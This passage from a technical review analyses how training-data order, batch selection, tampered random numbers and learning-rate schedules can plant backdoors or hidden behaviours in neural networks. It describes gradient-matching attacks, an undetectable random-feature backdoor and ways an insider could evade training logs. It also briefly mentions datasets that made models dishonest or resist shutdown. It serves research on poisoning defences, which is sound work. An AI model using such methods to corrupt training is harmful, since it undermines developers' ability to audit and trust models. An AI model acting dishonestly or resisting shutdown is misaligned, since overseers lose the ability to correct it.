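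Here p is the acceptable chance of failure, ε is the permitted error and σ is the spread of the batch gradients. The target lies z spreads from the average gradient, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. With a 5% chance of failure and a permitted error of a tenth of the spread, a target at the average takes about 36 draws. This rises to about 3,400 draws for a target three spreads from the average, and about 10 million for a target five spreads from it.

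With more weights, the search quickly becomes impractical, because a single batch has to match the target in every direction. If ten independent directions each need the same precision, even a target at the average takes about 300 billion draws. The formula that Shumailov and colleagues give for many weights yields a far lower number, but it only ensures that each direction is matched by some batch, not that one batch matches them all.

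The argument also requires genuine gradients to vary in every direction. In their example with two weights, the second part of the gradient is always twice the first, so no batch can produce the gradient (1, 1). The nearest possible gradient, (0.6, 1.2), is about 0.45 away. The same problem affects any network with more weights than training examples. VGG16, the network in the main backdoor experiment, has more than ten million weights, but the gradients of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs can span at most 50,000 directions.

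The matches were poor. In a test with batches of 32, the normalised error fell only from 1 to about 0.75 over 700 draws, mostly in the first hundred. The networks still learned the trigger. A plausible explanation is that each chosen batch pushes the model slightly in the poisoned direction, and these pushes add up over several updates while the mismatches partly cancel. A rough match would then be enough, even though the theory gives no reason to expect a close one.

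Shumailov and colleagues don't make it entirely clear how much of each batch the attacker chose. They write that the attack worked best when the batch combined ordinary images with images selected for their gradients, and that "natural" points filled up to 30% of it. This seems to mean that the attacker selected at least 70%, but the wording is ambiguous because the selected images are natural too. Selecting a larger share improves the gradient match but conflicts more with ordinary learning.

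They first tested the method by trying to change a network's answer for one randomly chosen image. This is much easier than planting a backdoor, which has to work on images the attacker has never seen. They trained four networks on clean data for ten epochs and then supplied 95 selected batches. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 switched to the attacker's label after about three to five batches, MobileNet after about ten and VGG-16 after about 50. Accuracy fell by at most 10% in each case.

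### How well the backdoors worked

In their main test, Shumailov and colleagues attacked VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with two triggers. One is a flag-like pattern over the whole image, and the other is nine white lines that blank out the top. Both are easy to see, and the paper describes each as affecting 30% of the image. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The figures after ± show the spread between target classes, not between repeated runs.

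| Training | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no attack | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Nine lines, black-box | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |
| Nine lines, white-box | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
| Flag, black-box | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| Flag, white-box | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Ordinary poisoning | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |

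The flag trigger clearly worked. With batches of 32, it succeeded 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model, not far below ordinary poisoning, and 56% of the time without access. The best result without access was 68%, with batches of 128, and at that size an attacker with access did about as well.

The backdoor also barely changed the model's accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer who checked only that score would have no reason for suspicion. With the white-box flag attack, accuracy was 78.5% at a batch size of 32, compared with 79.6% for the clean network, and at the larger batch sizes it was slightly higher than the clean network's.

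The nine-line trigger was much weaker. Without access to the model, it sent about 17% of images to the target class, compared with 10% by chance. Shumailov and colleagues say the method lets an attacker control what the network answers when it misclassifies an unfamiliar input, which could explain the difference between the triggers. A flag over the whole picture makes it hard to recognise, so the attacker can decide the wrong answer. The nine lines cover only the top, so the picture is often still recognisable. With the nine lines, the networks got 31% to 41% of images wrong, compared with 27% to 31% in the clean runs. The table gives only one set of clean runs for both triggers, so it is unclear how many flag-covered images a clean network would have misclassified.

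The paper describes the attack's length inconsistently. According to the text, the attacker inserted up to 20 selected batches for every 50,000 ordinary examples over ten epochs, and then 80 more. The caption to the results describes ten normal epochs followed by ten attack batches, and charts in the longer version by Shumailov and colleagues give 90. The discrepancy may not matter much, because most networks had learned the trigger after three to five selected batches. In all three accounts, the selected batches come last, so the scores do not show whether the backdoor would survive further training on clean data.

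The attack on the news classifier used a run of 50 commas as its trigger. When the attacker had access to the model, the success rate was 69% at a batch size of 32, 36% at 64 and 5% at 128, compared with 16%, 11% and 0.2% for the clean network. At the smallest batch size, the attack also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 5 points, which would make it easier to notice. The classifier was a very small network that averages word representations and passes the result through a few layers, and it has little in common with a modern language model.

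### Why this was not reordering

Shumailov and colleagues present their backdoors under the heading of batch replacement, their term for resampling. The attacker picked extra batches from the dataset and left the rest of it out of those updates. Their statement that the attacks "only change the order in which data are supplied to the model" is true of the attacks on accuracy but not of the backdoors.

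The distinction matters because resampling changes the sum of the gradients, while strict reordering and regrouping leave it the same to a first approximation. If an attacker can only reorder the data and puts the batches that push the model towards learning the trigger at the end of the epoch, the earlier batches will together push towards it less than an average selection would. An attacker who can resample can get the same late push and leave out the other batches.

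The paper's argument about stealth also applies mainly to the other attacks. Shumailov and colleagues point out that strict reordering and regrouping use the whole dataset and favour no example, which makes simple countermeasures difficult. The backdoor attack lacks this protection. An ordinary run of ten epochs uses each image exactly ten times. Another 80 batches of 32 images add 2,560 uses, which would appear in a log of each image's uses. But if the attacker never picked the same image twice for these batches, the log would look like that of a run stopped early in its eleventh epoch.

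Testing whether the attack works without resampling would be fairly simple. At a batch size of 32, one epoch of CIFAR-10 contains 1,563 batches, about five times as many as the 300 candidates in each search, so some of them should match a poisoned gradient about as well as the batches in the original attack did. The attacker could save those for the end of the last epoch and use the rest earlier. This would be strict reordering, and researchers could compare its success rate with the rate across many random shuffles. The attacker would have to choose the final batches before knowing the final weights, and the earlier batches would partly counteract the final ones. Shumailov and colleagues report no such experiment, so their results leave open whether strict reordering or regrouping could plant the same backdoor.

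The distinction also affects who could carry out the attack. In the comments under *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), a blog post on this work, readers discussed whether anyone who can modify the order could also change the data. One offered the counterexample of a contributor to a software project who proposes a single line of code that sets the random seed and describes it as making training more reproducible, a change few reviewers would object to.

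But a new seed could not plant the 2021 backdoor. It only selects an ordinary shuffle, which uses each example once per epoch and can't be adjusted as the weights change. The attacker could try many seeds beforehand and keep the one that produced the strongest unwanted behaviour. If that strength followed a bell curve across shuffles, the best of a million seeds would typically be just under five standard deviations above the average. Even that might not be enough for a behaviour that ordinary shuffles almost never produce, and each try would require a training run or a reliable way to approximate one with less computation.

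### Would it work on a larger model?

The backdoor evidence described here comes only from Shumailov and colleagues' experiments on small classifiers. They published their code, which makes the experiments easier to repeat. A later ordering attack, described in *Let the Neurons Die*, lowered accuracy but did not plant a backdoor.

Batch size is one obstacle to using the method on a language model. Averaging over more examples makes the gradients of random batches more alike, so the best of 300 is less likely to be unusual. Going from 32 examples to 128 halves the spread. The white-box results all fell as the batches grew, most steeply for the news classifier, although the black-box flag attack did not follow this pattern. K2-Horizon's batches contained almost 20 million tokens. An attacker who selected individual examples instead of random batches would have more control over such a batch,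 but would also need to know something about each example's gradient.

The search also takes a lot of computing power. In the CIFAR-10 attack, choosing each of 80 batches from 300 candidates means computing 24,000 batch gradients, while ten epochs of ordinary training at a batch size of 32 need only about 15,600. If five selected batches were enough, it would need 1,500. For a large language model, each candidate would take about as much computation as a full training step, which would be hard to hide inside a data loader. A smaller surrogate would need less computation, but its gradients might not resemble the target's.

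### Backdoors through other random numbers

Shumailov and colleagues note that SGD, like cryptography, depends on random numbers, and warn that a doctored generator could undermine either. Ross Anderson, a co-author of the paper, later worked on how to test random number generators. He reports that the tests cryptographers have long used are inadequate for machine learning, where some applications rely on very specific assumptions about their random inputs.

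Training programs use random numbers for more than shuffling the data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to plant a backdoor by tampering with a different random draw, leaving the training data unchanged. Unlike the 2021 attack, this method comes with a proof that the backdoor is undetectable, though the proof depends on an unproven assumption from cryptography.

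The construction applies to a simple kind of model called random Fourier features. The program draws many lists of random numbers. For each list, it multiplies the components of an input by the list's numbers, adds the products and a random offset, and takes the cosine of the total. Each cosine is one feature. Training leaves the lists unchanged and finds a weight for each feature. The model's yes-or-no answer depends on whether the weighted sum of the features is positive or negative.

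An untampered program draws the lists from a bell-shaped distribution. The attacker uses a distribution that looks the same, but its values bunch at regular intervals along a secret direction. Suppose they bunch at ±0.5, ±1.5, ±2.5 and so on, and each cosine completes one cycle per unit. Moving an input by one unit in the secret direction then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, plus or minus whole cycles. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer. The real construction blurs the bunching slightly, so the features reverse only approximately.

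Anyone who knows the secret direction can therefore reverse the model's answer on almost any input with a small change. To find the backdoor, anyone else would have to tell the bunched numbers from untampered ones. The proof assumes that no efficient program can do this, which follows if a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), which puts the construction into practice, explains that the backdoor is undetectable even to an inspector with full access to the weights. No statistical defence can detect it unless the assumption is false. The backdoors of Shumailov and colleagues have no such guarantee. They did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores, but a tool that searches a network for triggers might still find them.

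This proof doesn't depend on the order of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues allow any efficient method for finding the feature weights, including methods designed to resist small hostile changes to the input, and that method can process genuine examples in any honest order. The tampered numbers go directly into the model and stay there. The random numbers used to shuffle the data only determine when each example arrives, so they can affect the weights only through the gradients of real examples. The proof therefore doesn't show that a shuffle could hide a backdoor in the same way.

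It does show that an auditor could confirm every training example and its exact position and still miss a backdoor. A safeguard such as committing to a seed before training would have to cover all the program's random draws, including those that set the starting weights or features, not only the shuffle.

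## Can reordering teach a model something no example contains?

In the 2021 backdoor experiments, the attacker chose which examples the network saw. LeDoux, an independent researcher, used every example once per epoch and changed only their order. With some orders, the network learned to solve an arithmetic task almost perfectly, while with others it failed on nearly every new question. One of the successful networks also developed a pattern in its weights that came from the order of the examples and not from any single example.

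### Four orders of the same 300,000 sums

The task was addition modulo 9973, which means subtracting 9973 from any sum that reaches it, so 9,000 plus 2,000 makes 1,027. There are about 99 million possible pairs of numbers. LeDoux trained the model on 300,000 of them (0.3%), drawn at random, and tested it on a million others.

The network was a small two-layer transformer, the design behind today's language models. It trained with AdamW in batches of 256 for up to 5,000 epochs, stopping early if test accuracy reached 99.5%. All four runs began from the same weights and used the same pairs.

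| Order | How LeDoux arranged the pairs | Same order every epoch? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | By the remainder when the first number is divided by 99, then by the first number | Yes | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
| Fixed random | One random shuffle, reused | Yes | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| Fresh shuffle | A new random shuffle each time | No | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by answer | From the lowest answer to the highest | Yes | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

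Random guessing would get 0.01% of answers right. With fresh shuffles, the network memorised all its training pairs but got almost none of the others right. With the pairs sorted by answer, it did not learn the training pairs either. Each batch covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers and the next batch covered different ones, so successive updates kept undoing each other.

### How a network can add with waves

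A Fourier representation describes each number by its position on one or more waves. A wave's frequency is the number of full cycles it completes between 0 and 9973. You can picture each wave as a dial whose hand goes round once as the number rises from 0 to 9973 at frequency 1, and 101 times at frequency 101. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Subtracting 9973 needs no separate step, because it turns the hand back by a whole number of turns and leaves it in the same position.

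*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises how trained networks use this. The first layer represents each of the two numbers, a and b, at a few frequencies. The middle of the network combines them into waves for a + b. Each candidate answer c then gets a score:

score of c = sum, over the frequencies k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/9973)

The correct answer makes every cosine equal 1, the maximum. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. At frequency 101, an answer too high by one scores 0.998, and one too high by 99 scores 0.9999. Other frequencies give these wrong answers lower scores, so a few frequencies together can identify the correct answer.

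Because 9973 is prime, each of the 4,986 distinct frequencies gives its highest score to the correct answer, and nothing in the task favours one frequency over another. If a network consistently settles on a particular frequency, something other than the task must be the cause.

### Where the number 101 came from

LeDoux analysed the weights that represent each number. By the third epoch, the strongest frequency in the stride network was 101, which is 9973 divided by the stride of 99, rounded to the nearest whole number.

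The stride order starts each epoch with the pairs whose first number is 0, then 99, 198 and so on up to 9900. The next block goes through 1, 100, 199 and so on. At frequency 101, a wave completes one cycle every 98.7 numbers, so a step of 99 advances it by 1.0026 cycles, back to almost the same point. The first numbers of the pairs in any one batch therefore sit close together on this wave. Each new block starts about 1% of a cycle further on, so the starting points go round the wave once per epoch. At a typical frequency, steps of 99 land all over the cycle and their effects tend to cancel, but at frequency 101 they can add up to a consistent push, which is the same in every epoch.

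The network then added frequencies by doubling, with 202 becoming prominent at epoch 21, 404 at epoch 39 and 808 at epoch 61. The network trained on the fixed random order developed a different set of frequencies. Its strongest was 2205 by epoch 7, though 3234 later overtook it.

Two checks make coincidence very unlikely. LeDoux repeated the stride run with six seeds, each giving different starting weights and a different sample of 300,000 pairs. Frequency 101 was strongest every time, even in the one run that stalled at 20% to 25% accuracy. By contrast, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) presents a theory in which the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates each neuron. LeDoux also changed the stride to 50 and 150, for which the division predicts frequencies of 199 and 66. Short runs of 50 epochs produced those frequencies.

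The examples contain the rule of addition, so the network didn't learn that from their order. The spacing of 99 exists only between one example and the next, and it determined which of many equally good solutions the network adopted. The convergence theorems don't settle whether order can do this. LeDoux's experiment shows that it can, at least when thousands of solutions are equally good and a small influence is enough to select one.

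The order changed the weights in a way that a researcher can detect, but this is still not hidden behaviour. Both successful networks answered at least 99.5% of test questions correctly, and LeDoux does not report any kind of input on which they systematically differ.

### How far the result reaches

LeDoux ran the fresh shuffle and the sort by answer with only one seed each. All six runs with a fixed random order succeeded within 700 epochs, while the single run with fresh shuffles failed. If fresh shuffling made no difference, there would still be a one in seven chance that the only failure among these seven runs was the shuffled one. Luck is a less likely explanation given the earlier studies LeDoux cites, in which shuffled training needed roughly 25% to 35% of all pairs, though those studies used much smaller primes. But he used the same training settings for every order, so the comparison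 doesn't show how well fresh shuffling could do with settings tuned for it.

The experiment doesn't isolate the sequence of batches either. Moving an example to a different place usually also moves it to a different batch, so LeDoux changed the grouping as well as the order. He acknowledges this and treats the two as one. The grouping alone could matter a great deal. In stride order, a batch contains only eight or nine different first numbers, all at nearly the same point on the frequency-101 wave. Its average gradient might favour that frequency whatever batch came before it. Keeping these batches intact and reshuffling their sequence each epoch would test this, but LeDoux reports no such run.

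The successful orders also depended on repetition. By epoch 487, the stride network had been updated about 570,000 times on the same repeated sequence. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) note in *Reawakening knowledge* that language-model training typically uses each document only once, so there is no repeated order.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 randomly chosen news articles, one at a time with ten updates each, and kept the same random order for five epochs. After the model moved on from the first article, its loss on that article rose. But in the second epoch, the loss peaked at around the 60th article and then fell. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. When Yang and colleagues changed the order every epoch, the loss kept rising until the model trained on the article again.

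Each article formed its own batch, so this was strict reordering. The result shows that a language model's weights can hold traces of a sequence that none of the texts mentions. The effect was stronger in larger models and weak in the smallest, which had 160 million parameters. But the experiment measured only how well the models predicted the training articles and didn't test for other changes in behaviour.

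Most of the advantage of a fixed order disappeared when LeDoux used a larger share of the possible pairs. In a second experiment on addition modulo 97, he trained on 2,500 pairs, or 26.5% of the total, with five seeds for each order. All three orders in the table led to success. The table gives the average number of epochs each needed at different levels of weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights and discourages memorisation.

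| Weight decay | Stride | Fixed random | Fresh shuffle | Epochs saved by the better fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 230 | 253 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 390 | 381 | 437 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 1,206 | 1,776 | 32% |

The stride order never beat the random one here. LeDoux concludes that order matters most when the examples alone provide too little to learn from. That fits the results, but the second experiment also used a smaller network and smaller batches, so the amount of data may not explain the whole change.

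Modular addition is also unusually easy to influence through data order. LeDoux explains that any fixed order of the numbers contains some periodic pattern, and every frequency can serve as part of a solution, so even an order that wasn't designed to help tends to do so. He accepts that a consistent order might not help in other tasks. Someone trying to plant a backdoor could not count on this advantage.

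LeDoux also argues that order entirely explains the "grokking" delay in his main experiment. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Order can't explain this delay in every case. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) examines the delay in addition modulo 97 with all 1,882 training pairs in every batch, so there is no order to vary. LeDoux cites earlier work that found grokking under this kind of training, and he limits his broader claim to networks trained in smaller batches.

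### What the 85% figure measures

To get his figure of about 85% for the share of the gradient that depends on order, LeDoux saved the weights at the start of an epoch, ran the epoch and averaged its gradients. He then reran the epoch three times from the saved weights, each time in a new random order. The direction of the average gradient across these three runs shouldn't depend much on any particular order. He calls the part of the original gradient that lies along this direction the "content component", and the rest the "ordering component".

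The paper describes the result as a share of the gradient's norm (its length), but the formula divides squared lengths. The leftover share was 83% for the stride order, 84% for the fixed random order, 87% for fresh shuffles and 89% for the sort by answer. It was slightly higher for the two orders that failed, so it does not measure how much a network learned from its order. With fresh shuffles, a large leftover means only that two shuffled epochs from the same starting point produce quite different gradients. Most of those differences cancel over later epochs.

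Some of the leftover may not come from order. LeDoux trained with dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the units in parts of the network at each step. Running the same order twice with different random dropout choices would show how much of the leftover dropout accounts for, but he doesn't report that comparison.

His figures probably overstate the true share, though he presents them as lower bounds. An average of only three shuffled runs still contains noise, so the original gradient overlaps less with it than with the true direction, and the leftover looks larger. If each shuffled epoch's gradient is a shared part plus unrelated noise, a measured 87% would correspond to a true share of about 74%, which is still a majority.

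The "alignment" of about 0.4 that LeDoux reports between the ordering and content components restates the original split between them. It therefore adds no separate support for his view that order carries partly independent information. His method places the two components at right angles, so their alignment should be zero, but the formula in his appendix compares the whole gradient with the average from the shuffled runs. For the stride order, this gives 0.41, whose square is 0.17, the share that remains after subtracting the ordering component's 83%.

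LeDoux also estimated the correction that one batch makes to the next batch's gradient. In the stride, fixed random and fresh shuffle runs, the correction was 30 to 55 times as long as the gradient he observed, and almost identical to the content term, which is the second batch's original gradient. This similarity follows from how he calculated the content term, though he calls it a striking geometric structure. He added the observed gradient to the correction instead of measuring the content term separately, and adding a short vector to a much longer one barely changes the longer one's direction.

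The frequencies in the finished weights are much better evidence of lasting influence than any of these measurements.

### A teacher that controls the order

LeDoux's main safety concern is that data order could shape a model unnoticed, without any attacker. Developers increasingly use one model, the teacher, to write or select training data for another, the student. If they reward the teacher when the student improves, the reward will favour orders that make the student learn faster, even if nobody intends this and the teacher has no representation of why those orders work. The orders also influence which internal representations the student forms, but developers have no reason to check for this because all the usual scores improve. If the student then becomes the teacher of the next model, the effect could build up over generations.

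The arithmetic experiment supports this argument's claims that order can speed up learning and influence the representation, though only in one small network. The rest of the argument is conjecture. LeDoux takes the success of the fixed random order as a sign that a teacher would easily find something at least as effective. But that order worked by being repeated unchanged hundreds of times, on a task where almost any fixed order helps. A teacher that adapted the order to the student's progress would lose this repetition.

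Teachers with this kind of reward exist. In *Actor-Curator* (2026), a "curator" model sets the probability of drawing each problem and learns from how much the student model improves. In *CPMobius* (2026), a "coach" writes problems for a "player". The coach's reward is the player's success on those problems multiplied by its gain in accuracy on a separate test. Both teachers decide what the student trains on, not only the order. LeDoux writes that the conditions for his scenario are "likely already met in some production systems", but he names none.

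*Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to searching over order itself. Its method keeps the batches fixed and evolves a set of candidate orders by combining and mutating them. To avoid retraining the model for each candidate, it estimates the weights each order would produce, and it favours orders that should make the model better at predicting a validation text. This puts strict reordering under the kind of pressure LeDoux has in mind, but the search optimises for performance and does not check for hidden behaviour.

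A teacher trained with a reward can produce very precise effects when it also controls the wording. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained a generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles and rewarded each paraphrase for how far it moved a student towards a chosen goal. After GPT-2 trained on the paraphrases, the changes in one 21-by-21 corner of its output weights formed a QR code. In another experiment, the generator learned to write its paraphrases in a new language, although its instructions didn't mention one. This supports LeDoux's claim that a teacher can find a method that nobody described to it. But Thrush and colleagues chose the goals, and the effects came from the content of the paraphrases.

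Content can also have effects that nobody intended. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, cite a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered after the model's release. They searched automatically for more cases and collected 6,575 datasets that between them induce eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model was correct in 86%. A teacher that can write or select the data could therefore pass on unexpected behaviour without relying on its order.

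Nobody appears to have published a replication of LeDoux's experiment or a test of his argument about teachers. In a direct test, the teacher would order a fixed dataset, use every example once per epoch and be rewarded only for the student's accuracy. Researchers could compare its students with others trained on ordinary shuffles. If LeDoux is right, the teacher's students should learn faster and share distinctive internal representations. His argument gives less reason to expect harmful behaviour. Because the reward depends only on accuracy, any harm would have to be a side effect of orders that speed up learning.

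As a precaution, LeDoux recommends that an independent process shuffle the data after the teacher produces them. Shuffling would remove the teacher's control over order and any benefit from a planned curriculum, but it would not change the content of the data.

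## Do curricula change what language models learn, or only how fast?

Bengio and colleagues argued in *Curriculum Learning* (2009) that showing a network easy examples before hard ones could speed up training and lead to a better solution. Later tests were mostly disappointing. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur compared easy-first, hard-first and random orders on standard image datasets in *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021) and found little difference between them. Easy-first training helped only when training time was short or some labels were wrong.

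A curriculum can plant behaviour only if it changes the skills or habits of the finished model, not just how fast the model learns. Language models are a better place to look for this effect than image classifiers because they are usually trained on each document only once, so the order determines which data they learn from at each stage.

### Three ways to sort 300 billion tokens

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens each. They cut the text into samples of 2,048 tokens, and every model saw the same samples once. For each size, one model got them in a random order. Three others got them sorted from low to high by a linguistic score:

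- **Age of acquisition:** the age at which people usually learn the words in the sample.
- **Word frequency:** how common the words are in everyday English.
- **Verb variation:** how many different verbs the sample contains.

Sorting the samples this way is regrouping, and it also produces strong staging. The scores are only rough measures of difficulty. The frequency order starts with samples that contain rare words, but many of these are code or structured data, in which a model can often predict the next token easily. Starting with rare words is therefore not reliably hard-first training. Some samples at the top of the verb scale are lists of verbs.

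The models were then tested on BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests that check whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. Averaged over the model sizes, sorting by verb variation raised accuracy by about 9 points on questions in which a word such as "what" stands for the object of a verb. The gain was largest in models of up to 70 million parameters and absent at 410 million. The frequency order lowered accuracy by about 14 points on phrases such as "at least" and "at most". The age-of-acquisition order made no consistent difference.

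Testing three curricula on 67 tests gives about 200 comparisons, so a few large differences could occur by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the verb variation result, because much of the accuracy advantage disappeared when Elgaar and Amiri reversed the order in one small model, sorting the samples from high to low. But for most model sizes they compared the curricula with only one random order, which doesn't show how much the scores vary between shuffles.

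The frequency result is the closest any of these curricula came to a hidden change. A 14-point loss on one of 67 tests lowers the average by only about 0.2 points, so a developer who checked only the average would miss it. But this was a loss of skill that nobody chose in advance, not a specific response that someone wanted the model to give.

### The same phases, at a different pace

Elgaar and Amiri tested whether the curricula changed the course of training by calculating 14 summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool that divides a series of measurements into a few recurring states, to the 14-million-parameter models from all four orders together, allowing five states. The models went through the same states in the same sequence whatever the order of their data, but some spent longer in particular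 states.

This suggests that curricula mainly change how fast models learn. But 14 summary statistics can't show whether a model interprets "at least" correctly, let alone whether it responds to a rare trigger. Two models could pass through the same five states and still behave differently on unusual inputs.

Order also affected stability. In the smaller models trained on randomly ordered data, the loss fell at first but later rose. Their gradients were noisier, and the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, came to rely on fewer directions. The sorted orders largely avoided these problems. These differences did not appear in shorter runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens. Elgaar and Amiri contrast their results with the early efficiency gains that Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues studied in *Beyond Random Sampling*, whose main runs used 10 or 20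 billion tokens.

The stability gaps narrowed as models grew and had mostly closed at 410 million parameters. An extra comparison at 1 billion showed only small differences. The smallest models were trained on unusually many tokens for their size, about 21,000 per parameter. The 410-million model had about 730 per parameter, close to the roughly 690 of K2-Horizon's 32-billion model. The stability benefit may therefore be specific to very small models trained for a very long time.

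### Sorting by difficulty also sorts by source

The training text came from the Pile, a collection that includes code, scientific abstracts and web pages. These sources differ in vocabulary and style, so sorting by a linguistic score also sorts by source. The frequency order put much of the GitHub code early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. The random order kept roughly the same mixture throughout.

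A difference between two models could therefore come from the difficulty of the text at each stage, its source, or both. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these. Their suggested explanation for the "at least" result depends partly on source: the model saw a lot of code and templated text early on, and less of the ordinary prose that shows how such phrases work. Sorting the samples within each source, while keeping the mix of sources constant, would test this.

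The confound doesn't weaken the evidence that order had an effect, because all the models trained on the same samples. But it makes a particular skill harder to target, because someone who wanted to weaken it would need to know whether to reorder the text by difficulty or by source.

### Why good data placed last can go to waste

The learning rate scales every update, so it affects how much each example changes the model. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training because smaller steps reduce the noise from individual batches, but smaller steps also reduce what the model learns from those batches. A curriculum that puts the best data last therefore trains on that data with the smallest steps.

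Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested this with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on 30 billion tokens of web text, sorted from worst to best by an automatic quality score. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order clearly beat a random one. With a standard schedule, in which the rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, much of the advantage disappeared. By the end of that schedule, a given gradient moved the weights only 1/300 as far as it would have at the peak.

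Luo and colleagues remedied this by either lowering the learning rate only to about a third of its peak or keeping it constant and averaging the weights from the last few checkpoints, which reduces noise without shrinking the steps. Combining both methods with the sorted order raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random shuffling with standard decay. They argue that earlier studies found little benefit from curricula partly because they used learning-rate schedules tuned for random orders. The same could apply to Elgaar and Amiri, who kept Pythia's original schedule for every order.

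*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) tested where in training to place a fixed block of data. Ten models of 610 million parameters were trained on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion of a code-rich mixture, which was placed in a different tenth of each run. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The models predicted new code best when the code mixture came before the drop, even though the loss fell quickly after it. This placement also beat spreading the code evenly through the run, so the advantage came from timing rather than from a change in the overall mixture.

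Their explanation uses weight decay, which makes the effect of old updates fade. The final weights are in effect a weighted average of all the updates, in which each update counts in proportion to:

learning rate at that step × weight decay × (the product, over all later steps, of 1 − learning rate × weight decay)

Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and a weight decay of 0.1, and the learning rate drops from 0.003 to 0.00003 after step 7,000.

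| Position of the update | Learning rate | Share of the final average |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.003 | 0.000036 |
| Just before the drop | 0.003 | 0.000297 |
| End of training | 0.00003 | 0.000003 |

An update just before the drop counts about 100 times as much as one at the end. An update at the start counts about 12 times as much, although the formula overstates the influence of early updates because the rest of the model changes after them. Bergsma and colleagues correct for this and can then predict, before training, which positions' data the finished model will retain best. Momentum made little difference to these positions. Its memory lasts for tens of steps, compared with about 3,300 for weight decay in this example.

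The learning-rate schedule can reverse which of two data orders is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs with a fixed amount of special data, usually mathematics. In the main experiment, a 630-million-parameter model that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text continued training for another 21 billion tokens. Saving all the mathematics for a final stage gave better results on mathematics when the learning rate stayed constant, but mixing it with web text from an earlier point was better when the learning rate fell throughout the additional training.

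In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the decay started, the best results came from lowering the learning rate only over the last 10% to 40% of the period containing special data. Concentrating the mathematics at the end also generally raised the loss on web text, whether the rate fell or stayed constant. So under the constant rate, the order of the data shifted the balance between mathematics and web text rather than just speeding up learning.

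The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, describes a similar interaction. Its developers raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This gave the best score, 38.10, when the learning rate stayed at its peak until that point. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, the curated data slightly reduced the score. The rate had already fallen to about 12% of its peak by the last 10% of training, which the developers suggest was too low for the model to adapt to the new data. Adding curated data also changed the content of the training set, so the experiment is weaker evidence about order than the runs with a fixed amount of mathematics.

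These results imply that an insider could also influence a model without changing its data or the order of that data, by moving the start of the learning-rate decay. This would change how much each stretch of text affected the model. A log of the examples and their order would not reveal the change unless it also included the learning rate.

### Reordering examples during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset for several epochs, so the order of the examples can change each time. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Fine-Grained Data Ordering Improves Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*. Their method, FOT, estimates each example's difficulty from its relevance to the model and adjusts the training order in every epoch accordingly. FOT improved results by an average of 2.4% over the baselines across large-scale continued pretraining and small-scale supervised fine-tuning.

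An average gain of that size could hide losses on particular skills, as the average did in the grammar tests. The method resembles the 2021 attack on accuracy, in which Shumailov and colleagues used a surrogate model's losses to re-sort the data each epoch. Code that re-sorts data this way can therefore have a legitimate purpose, so a reviewer who found it in a data loader would have less reason to be suspicious.

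### Harmlessness first or helpfulness first

Effects are larger when developers swap the order of whole tasks. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3 on two sets of preferences, one rewarding harmless answers and the other helpful ones. The plain method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

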